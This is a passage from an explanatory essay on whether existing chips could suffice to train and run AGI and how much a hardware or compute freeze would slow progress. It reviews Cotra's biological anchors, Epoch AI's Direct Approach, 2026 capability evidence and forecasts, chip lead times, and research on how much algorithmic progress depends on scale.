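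The correction also means that a compute freeze would preserve much more of the growth in effective compute than Cotra's model implied, provided algorithms could keep improving without more hardware. Better algorithms supplied about a fifth of that growth (in logarithms) on her numbers, but almost half on the newer ones.

The strange anchors mattered less than one might expect. Alexander notes that the anchors that require the least and most computing roughly cancel out, so removing all but the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the date. This is somewhat reassuring only if the medium-horizon anchor is itself about right.

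### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a way to estimate training compute without biology. Their Direct Approach starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts how a language model's errors shrink as the model and its training data grow:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and A and B are constants. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the rest of the model's error, and they approach zero as N and D grow.

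The next step is to convert that shortfall into a measure of ability: how much text a judge must read to tell whether a human expert or the model wrote it. Each token gives the judge a little evidence, and the smaller the shortfall, the more tokens the judge needs. If a judge still can't tell after about 5,600 tokens, the length of a scientific paper, the model can presumably write papers about as well as a scientist.

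Nobody knows exactly how long such a text must be before the model is good enough to transform the economy. Epoch AI polled its staff and got estimates from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. In a second poll, the median estimate was that a human judge is 53 times slower than an ideal one. Using the geometric mean of the first range and the median from the second poll, a human judge would need about 21,000 tokens and an ideal judge about 400.

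These guesses strongly affect the estimate of required computing because the shortfall shrinks slowly as training compute grows. If a developer divides computing between N and D in the best way, the shortfall is inversely proportional to training compute raised to the power of about 0.15 (0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62), so halving it takes about 90 times as much computing. Epoch AI calls the human judge's slowness perhaps the most subjective number in the model. The middle 70% of answers for it runs from about 10 to 290, and moving from one end to the other changes the required computing by a factor of roughly four billion.

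The modellers meant the result as a soft upper bound. A model that can imitate a scientist's papers this closely can do the scientist's reasoning, but automating that reasoning may take less compute than copying all of a person's habits of expression. To get a central estimate, the modellers shifted the distribution down, reducing each requirement's distance above 10^25 FLOP to five-sevenths of its original size on a logarithmic scale, so 10^32 FLOP became 10^30. They also lowered the probability of requirements near 10^25 FLOP, since training runs of that size had not produced transformative AI.

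Combined with forecasts of spending, chips and algorithms, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI described this as an extrapolation of trends, not its considered view. The scaling law is based on internet text and might not hold for scientific writing, or for models many orders of magnitude larger than those it was fitted to.

The model assumes that owners replace chips after three years if performance improves by 30% a year, but keep them for twelve if improvement stops. A dollar of hardware would then buy four times as many operations over its life, provided the chips physically lasted that long. This would offset part of what buyers lose under a design freeze.

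### Is there a stable number to estimate?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argued that Cotra's whole approach was a mistake. The piece is an imaginary dialogue that begins with Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec used his estimate for the retina to calculate that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed, and AI would match people, by about 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but AI still did not match people.

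Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing it takes to build a mind at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate the amount of computing available. But knowledge is hard to measure, and Yudkowsky says "we know almost nothing" about how much computing each level of knowledge would require. Knowing one of the three precisely doesn't help if the estimate of another could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

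He doesn't think the brain sets a minimum either. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a chip could do more efficiently in sequence. The brain also uses about half a million times as much energy as the physical minimum for its computation. Someone who understood intelligence well could therefore build AGI with much less computing than a brain uses, while someone who understood little might need far more, or fail no matter how much they had.

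Cotra had anticipated part of this, arguing in her report that by the time a developer can afford one very expensive route to transformative AI, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, defended the report on the same grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on his blog Cold Takes. On this view, the numbers only need to describe a method that would work, even if nobody ends up building AGI that way.

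Yudkowsky answered that it might not work, because he expected a GPT-style model scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized network to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. If so, the estimate is not an upper bound. Karnofsky replied that something fairly close to existing methods, with decades of further innovation, would probably be enough, though he too called this tentative. He also defended Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020, which he thought looked impressive compared with what most people would have said in 1988, that human-level AI was nowhere near.

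The evidence since then favours Karnofsky on whether the method works. As Alexander notes, the scaling laws have mostly held and no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. Models descended from GPT-3 have improved far beyond the point where Yudkowsky expected them to stall. This differs somewhat from the test he described, because developers also taught models to reason at length before answering. That takes more computing when the model runs, which Cotra's formula doesn't include. Yudkowsky was closer on dates, though. He expected AGI well before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed early or because researchers would find something better.

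The two sides are also closer on the main question than the argument suggests. Cotra's figures for the computing requirement are for 2020, and she expected them to fall. The two sides disagree about whether they fall smoothly enough to extrapolate. If they do, one can estimate how many years of algorithmic progress would make up for a given shortage of chips. But if they fall in sudden jumps, such estimates are unreliable, and a single discovery could make AGI possible on hardware that had seemed far too weak.

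When we assess a proposed hardware halt, a sound upper bound on the computing needed to train AGI can show that existing chips are enough, if they can supply that much. But no such estimate can show that existing chips are too few, because it covers only methods people have already thought of.

### Why do brains need so little training?

A comparison by Byrnes suggests how much computing a better training method might save. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computing as the engineer then uses in a year of work. Karnofsky had put the same ratio for AI, training compute to a year of running compute, at several hundred million, which is about seven orders of magnitude higher.

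The larger figure is an extrapolation to a model much bigger than any that existed. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, and each token takes about three times as much computing in training as in use. If the model produces three tokens a second, about the speed of human speech, its training took as much computing as running it for roughly 10,000 years. That ratio of training to running is still 500 times the brain's. A network with Cotra's 3 × 10^14 parameters, trained on a typical 20 tokens per parameter, would take as much computing to train as running it for about 200 million years at the same speed.

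Training costs rise faster than running costs as models grow, because bigger models need more data. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak explained that a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to run but a hundred times as much to train, since it must process ten times as many examples. He estimated that, at 2022 prices, training a model with 10 trillion parameters would cost $50 billion, and one with 100 trillion, $5 trillion. He concluded that finding a way around this quadratic growth could be crucial.

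Byrnes credits the researcher Carl Shulman with one explanation for the brain's low ratio, which is that people die too soon. A network as large as the brain might ideally train for millions of years, but early humans could not have delayed having children for that long. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it is the main reason. People's skills often level off well within a lifetime, and he suspects that the brain's learning method follows different scaling laws.

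The scaling law in Epoch AI's model gives some support to Byrnes. Its data term, B/D^0.28, doesn't shrink as the model grows. At one lifetime of reading, about three billion tokens, this term is 3.6 times as large as it was for GPT-3. So a language model that followed this law could not make up for so little text by being as big as a brain. People do learn language from about that much text, which suggests that they learn differently. However, they also learn from sight, touch and other people, which the law doesn't include.

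### A method that needs little computing

In "Foom & Doom" (2025), Byrnes argues that the first AGI may come from a different kind of algorithm that needs little computing. If, as he estimated earlier, running an AGI takes 10^14 FLOP/s and training it takes as much computing as running it for 20 years, training would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. This is less than DeepMind used for AlphaStar in 2019. A thousand H100s at a third of their peak speed could do it in just over a day, and one RTX 4090 gaming card in about nine years.

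If Byrnes is right, limits on the largest training runs would not address the danger, because the discovery need not come from a company with a huge data centre. He points out that researchers tinker far more on small clusters than on large ones. A university group or startup that found a method with a much better scaling law might scale it up to human level on the machines it already had. Thousands of groups would still have enough hardware to do this after a production halt or even a large cut in compute.

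Jacob Cannell disagrees with Byrnes and thinks that training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory it needs. That would rule out a single gaming PC, but that many GPUs are a tiny fraction of the world's chips, so his estimate hardly changes the conclusion about a hardware halt.

A more serious problem is that a newborn's brain may already contain learning machinery that took evolution a vast amount of trial and error to find. If so, childhood is only the last step of training, and one lifetime's computing greatly understates the computing needed for the whole process. The genome's 750 megabytes limit how much information evolution can have passed on, which fits Byrnes's view that a small team could find the necessary structure, but even a short program can be extremely hard to discover.

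Researchers might also never find the brain's method, or find it only after they have built AGI in a way that takes more computing, as Byrnes accepts. So far, the approach that has worked is scaling up. The brain is good evidence that efficient learning is possible, but it doesn't show how soon anyone will work out how to do it.

Finally, the figure of 6 × 10^22 FLOP covers one successful training run, not the search for the algorithm. A chip shortage could still delay that search, even if any well-equipped university could repeat the final run afterwards.

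## Do the AI systems of 2026 show that existing hardware is enough?

Estimates of the hardware AGI needs, based on brains and scaling laws, span a very wide range. The AI systems of 2026 offer more direct evidence because they run on existing chips. They have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century, which makes it harder to believe that AGI needs hardware far beyond today's. But they also fail at things skilled people do routinely, and it isn't clear whether more computing would fix those failures.

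### Famous proofs and tasks that take days

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Inc. Russia reports that the original proof had more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that it passed the main independent checks by Andrew Sutherland of MIT. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* reports that OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts with solutions to 377 open questions in mathematics.

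AI agents also do a growing share of AI research. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that by October, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole gain.

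### What they still do poorly

OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involve writing the software that runs finished models. They also have trouble planning experiments and judging which research is worth doing. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the people who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, credited all its central ideas to humans. Some of these people developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

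In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that popular benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. He compares the length of tasks at which agents succeed 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. In real work, the figure is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. One reason is that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Another is that they measure length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster.

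The 16-minute figure is compatible with OpenAI's results on longer tasks because success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. Agents too unreliable for a half-hour job can still finish a third of the jobs that would take a person most of a day. Such agents are very useful to a researcher who checks the results, but an AGI would have to be about as reliable as a skilled person.

AI may have a more basic weakness in work where success is hard to judge. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes an experiment from earlier in the year, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The experimenters took the research questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave each to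 an agent, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' two write-ups and rejected both.

The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When automated reviews pointed out problems, they mostly added caveats. This evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. OpenAI has also released two stronger models since. Still, a system that is good at proving theorems could fail in these ways, because a mathematician working in Lean finds out at once whether a step is valid.

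### What short forecasts imply about hardware

Several prominent forecasters now expect AGI, or something near it, within about three years. If they are right, it will run mostly on chips that are already installed, on order or designed. They forecast different milestones, however, and some of these are much harder to reach than AGI.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate for "minimal AGI" from 50% to 65% in November, Inc. Russia reports. He defined the term in an earlier interview, covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, gave his forecast in October in Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change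 radically*. The longest forecast in the table comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters surveyed in April and May. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports the panel's results.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Meaning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
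| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | Can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | Has the full cognitive range of the human brain | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| LEAP panel | AGI | Beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

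Legg's milestone is a little easier than AGI, if AGI means matching a skilled person, and he expects "full AGI" to take three to six years longer. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is well beyond AGI. A Superhuman AI Researcher might be neither easier than AGI nor well beyond it, since it only has to be good at AI research.

If AGI arrives by some date, the chips that exist on that date must have been enough, so the probability that they are enough is at least as high as the probability that AGI arrives by then. Anyone who accepts Legg's 65% should think it at least 65% likely that the chips in use at the end of 2027 can train and run a minimal AGI. The probability could be much higher, because the chips might be enough even if nobody finds the right method in time. For the same reason, a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050 doesn't imply that today's chips are too weak.

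This reasoning is valid, but its conclusion is no more certain than the forecasts it relies on, and they have been changing fast. In August, even the AI Futures Project member with the shortest timelines gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The group has since shortened its timelines, mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Hassabis has also changed his forecast. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

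The recent record gives some reason to take the short forecasts seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI experts and expert forecasters had all expected too little. Leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much. The progress they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months.

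The short forecasts also assume that computing keeps growing. Lifland and colleagues say that theirs hold only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their simplest methods extend recent rates of progress, which developers achieved while adding chips quickly. In their more detailed model, the requirement for automating coding, an earlier milestone, is an amount of effective compute (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). So the model can predict that a milestone will arrive in 2027 even if the chips of 2026 would not have been enough to reach it that year.

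### Which hardware could arrive in time?

The longer it takes to add hardware, the more of the hardware for a given date is already settled. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated these lead times, the delays between deciding to invest in computing and being able to use it. The last column applies them to projects that start in December 2026.

| Project | Lead time | Ready if started now |
|---|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About half a year | Mid-2027 |
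| Building a data centre | 1–2 years | Late 2027 to late 2028 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years | Late 2028 |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years | Late 2030 to late 2031 |

Some projects go much faster. xAI built Colossus, a data centre with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Others are slower, and Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to take four to five years. Chip factories are harder to build quickly, partly because chipmaking machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

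On these estimates, any AGI that arrives before 2028 will use chips from factories that already exist, and most of those chips will run in data centres that are already built or under construction. Hassabis's forecast of late 2028 to late 2029 is still too early for a new factory to matter, but upgraded factories and new data centres could contribute by then. The company leaders' six-month predictions sometimes slipped by a factor of three. If his forecast slipped as much, AGI would arrive between 2032 and 2035, and factories that nobody has started could supply the chips.

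Epoch AI also expected growth to slow because lead times would lengthen by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing. OpenAI's computing was growing about 2.2-fold a year, a rate that would have given it a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. But developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by devoting a larger share of their chips to training.

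### The same chips, or the same number of chips?

AGI in 2027 would show that the present generation of chips is enough, at least if that generation includes Nvidia's Rubin, because a later design would have too little time to contribute much. If the shortest forecasts are right, freezing chip designs today would therefore do little to prevent AGI. A freeze would matter more if Hassabis's longer forecast is right.

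It would not show that the current number of chips is enough, because chips on order are not yet in use and most of those due in 2027 have yet to be made. Satariano and colleagues project that the world's stock of chips will grow tenfold in the three years to the end of 2028, or about 2.15-fold a year. At that rate, 54% of the chips sold by the end of 2027, and 78% of those sold by the end of 2028, would be made after today. If the stock instead grew 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, the shares would be 62% and 85%.

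Even if chip production stopped, a single developer might get as many chips as it had expected. Suppose it uses 10% of the world's computing power today and needs what would have been a 10% share at the end of 2027 had production continued. In the slower projection, that is about 22% of today's stock, which it could in theory buy or rent from other users. Perhaps three or four developers could do this at once, but the whole industry couldn't. If one leading company needs only its planned 2027 computing power to build AGI, a production halt might make AGI more expensive without preventing it.

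The problem developers complain of also looks more like a shortage of chips than a need for better ones. In April 2026 Hassabis called computing power the biggest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). More chips of an existing design would ease that bottleneck.

The number of chips also limits how many copies of an AGI could run. *Что будет после AGI* (2026) reports that Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind expects the number of AI agents that available computing can support to grow more than a thousandfold by 2030, even on a cautious estimate. Most of that growth would not happen if computing stayed at today's level and algorithms improved only threefold a year. So existing chips might be enough for the first AGI but far too few for AGI to take over a large part of the world's work.

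### Would more computing close the gap?

If agents are bad at open-ended work only because developers haven't yet trained them on enough of it, the chips already on order may be enough. But in Cotra's formula, slower feedback means more training compute. A proof checker gives feedback almost at once, while a researcher may wait months to learn whether a project was worth doing. If a model had to learn research from feedback that slow, the compute needed could be closer to Cotra's long-horizon estimate than to the short-horizon one, and all existing chips together fall far short of the long-horizon estimate.

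OpenAI's results are some evidence against the long-horizon estimate. Its agents' success on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, too quickly for developers to have trained them mainly by waiting for the results of long projects, so skills learned from quick feedback seem to carry over to longer work. But researchers had chosen which tasks to delegate, and these tasks were still much shorter than work that takes months.

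The missing ingredient could also be a new idea. Hassabis has said that AI still needs to learn continually from experience, remember better and reason more consistently. Genewein notes that researchers disagree about whether they can fix such weaknesses by developing existing designs or will need fundamentally new ones. In the experiment with the two unpublished papers, both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model-use budget unspent. They had enough computing to keep working but lacked the judgement to use it well, so running the same models for longer would probably not have helped.

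Even if the missing piece is a new idea, a shortage of chips could still slow the search for it. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, OpenAI has cautioned that the supply of computing may increasingly determine how fast it can run experiments.

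## How much progress in algorithms depends on more computing?

In the earlier example of a developer whose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 44% of the growth in effective compute would continue after a compute freeze. That figure is right only if algorithms would improve just as fast on a fixed stock of chips. If much of the improvement comes from growth in computing, a freeze would stop most of the progress and delay AGI for much longer.

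### How fast have algorithms improved?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites two measurements of past algorithmic progress. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, took only 1/44 as much compute by 2019. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they used data on 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months).

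In that estimate, performance meant skill at predicting text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure, combining the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then modelled a model's place on the scale as:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share a recipe but differ in size. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. The uncertainty is large, mainly because k is hard to estimate. The first two Llama families imply a four- to fivefold reduction each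 year and the third implies a twentyfold reduction, and Ho and colleagues can't explain the difference.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal essay from 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year for progress in algorithms. That figure includes post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a system that reasons at length. The essay calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess might change from one day to the next.

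| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | Not given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Many benchmarks, to 2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

All the language-model estimates rely on comparing models that companies happened to build. Few companies disclose their training compute, and those that spend the most on computing may also have the best algorithms, which makes it hard to separate the effect of one from the other. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this problem could have distorted the 2024 estimate by as much as a factor of nine.

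Taken at face value, the Rosetta Stone figures suggest that progress in algorithms depends little on hardware. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms would have contributed around 0.3 of that even if training compute had stayed fixed. On these numbers, a compute freeze would leave more than half of the progress in place. But the formula assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, and Ho and colleagues say they have too little data to test this.

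### Testing the improvements one by one

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They began with ablations, experiments in which they replaced one part of a working model with an older version and measured how much more training the model then needed. Their test model had only 3.6 million parameters and was a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

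Most of the newer parts helped only a little. A better activation function, which sets how each artificial neuron responds to its input, made training 1.17 times as efficient. A better way of encoding word order gave a factor of 1.44, and a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave 1.67. The largest gain, 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal signals at a steady size. New schedules for how fast the model learns made less than a 5% difference.

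These gains also overlap. Measured separately, the gains from four newer parts multiply to 3.55, but reverting all four at once showed that together they made the transformer only 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing parts separately can therefore exaggerate what each contributed.

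They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, a type of network common in language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. At this small scale the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. They then included published estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested: threefold for better data, twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

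### Why the transformer's advantage grows

Scale-dependent improvements, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing used, could account for much of the missing factor. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. For each type they fitted a curve:

excess loss = A × (training compute)^(−α)

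Excess loss is the part of a model's prediction error above 1.9, the estimated minimum for any model. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

This small difference has a large effect on how much compute each model needs. At an excess loss of 3.4, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. Reducing the excess loss to 2.5 means dividing it by 1.36, which takes 1.36^(1/0.093), or about 27, times as much compute as before for the transformer and 1.36^(1/0.067), or about 98, times as much for the LSTM. The gap between them therefore grows by a factor of 98 ÷ 27, or about 3.6, from 7.9-fold to roughly 29-fold.

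On these curves, each tenfold increase in the transformer's training compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times as large. At the scale of 2017's models, the advantage is about 77-fold. By contrast, four later improvements to the transformer seem to help by about the same factor at every scale, since a version without them had almost the same exponent as the modern one.

The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow equally, so the same increase in compute would make each about 3.2 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit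 of the new rule using the same scaling law as Epoch AI's Direct Approach. The two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan tested, but the older rule wastes more and more compute as training runs get larger.

Extending all this to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (new rule for size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

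On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this total. The earlier estimate of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times this total. Better data, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

### How much of the gain would survive a freeze?

A compute freeze would have removed less than 88% of the progress, because a scale-dependent improvement can also be very useful at the old scale. If training runs had stopped growing in 2017, developers could still have switched to transformers and gained about 77-fold, missing only the later rise to 352-fold.

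Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) compares efficiency gains with growing and fixed compute, using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper. With growing compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. On a logarithmic scale, the gain with fixed compute is about half the gain with growing compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the Gundlach results as efficiency gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier, which implies a similar share.

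If a hardware freeze eliminates half of the threefold yearly algorithmic gain in the earlier example, 22% of the growth in effective compute remains, rather than 44%.

Even 22% may be too high for a future freeze. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from switching to the transformer, and developers have already made that switch. Without another discovery of that size, efficiency at fixed compute would improve much more slowly.

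There are also reasons to think it may be too low. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale makes new kinds of improvement possible. A freeze today would come at a scale vastly larger than 10^18 FLOP, and researchers have had little time to look for the improvements possible at that scale. They have also had good reason to look for methods that suit larger training runs, because they expected more chips every year. If they knew their computing would stay fixed, they would probably put more effort into methods that help at the existing scale.

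Forecasters can easily miss this problem because the measured rate of progress depends on the algorithm they compare against. Suppose a developer trains a larger transformer each year, always with the same mixture-of-experts design. Its algorithms seem to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because an LSTM would fall further behind at each new scale. They don't improve at all compared with an ordinary transformer, because they are twice as efficient at every scale. A forecaster who assumed that the 63% would continue through a compute freeze would be predicting gains that come only from larger training runs.

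### The limits of very small experiments

The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP per training run, and the 3,360-fold figure applies to runs more than 10,000 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the gap between the two exponents. If the curves keep their measured values at 10^16 FLOP but the gap is 25% smaller or larger, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If those values also change, it ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in each case, but its size is very uncertain.

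The LSTM's exponent is less certain than the transformer's. Other groups have found similar exponents for transformers, which researchers spent years learning to scale, but there is little research on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for LSTMs might close part of the gap. For example, researchers long thought that SGD, a simple optimiser, was much worse than the usual optimiser for training transformers, until a 2025 paper found settings that almost removed the difference.

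Testing larger models would help answer the question, but it would need more chips. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, and Epoch AI understood from Gundlach that a shortage of computing had kept the experiments small.

They may also have underestimated how much algorithmic progress depends on scale. They treat the gain from the mixture-of-experts design as twofold at every scale, but Forethought cites two papers in which the gain is larger and grows with compute. One finds a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other finds a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP.

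The reconstruction ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length by rewarding correct answers. Forethought suspects that this method depends on scale as well, since developers can reward correct answers only if the model sometimes produces them. Nobody has measured how much the method depends on scale.

### Better data and smaller models

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be progress in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using public training recipes and collections of text from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, training was 12 times as efficient with the newest data as with the oldest, and 3.7 times as efficient with the newest recipe as with the oldest. Improving both together raised efficiency about 1.57-fold a year, well below most of the estimates for larger models.

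If algorithmic progress comes mainly from better data, a compute freeze might slow it less. Researchers can use small models to test many ways of selecting text. Patel and Han also found that improvements in data and recipes were mostly independent. But they caution that careful selection may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas a large one may do better with a bigger, messier collection.

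Some gains from data also require training a large model first. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. During a freeze, distillation could greatly reduce the compute needed for existing abilities, but it wouldn't by itself produce a model more capable than the largest one.

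Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a similar contrast in data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Over the period, algorithmic improvements shared across the industry had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The compute used for the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold, and compute accounted for 80–90% of frontier performance. But among major developers, the compute needed for a low score fell 50-fold. This suggests that a compute freeze would slow improvement in the best models much more than it would slow the spread of existing abilities to models that use less compute.

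The comparison probably understates recent algorithmic progress at the frontier. The best model in its final period is GPT-4.5, yet Ho and colleagues rate OpenAI's slightly older o1 as more capable. The o1 model reasons at length before it answers. According to one estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues, switching to such models is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models also cost much more to run. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if nearly all progress comes from larger training runs.

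### What AI researchers expected

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked respondents to estimate how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade with only half as much of a given input. The inputs were researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms.

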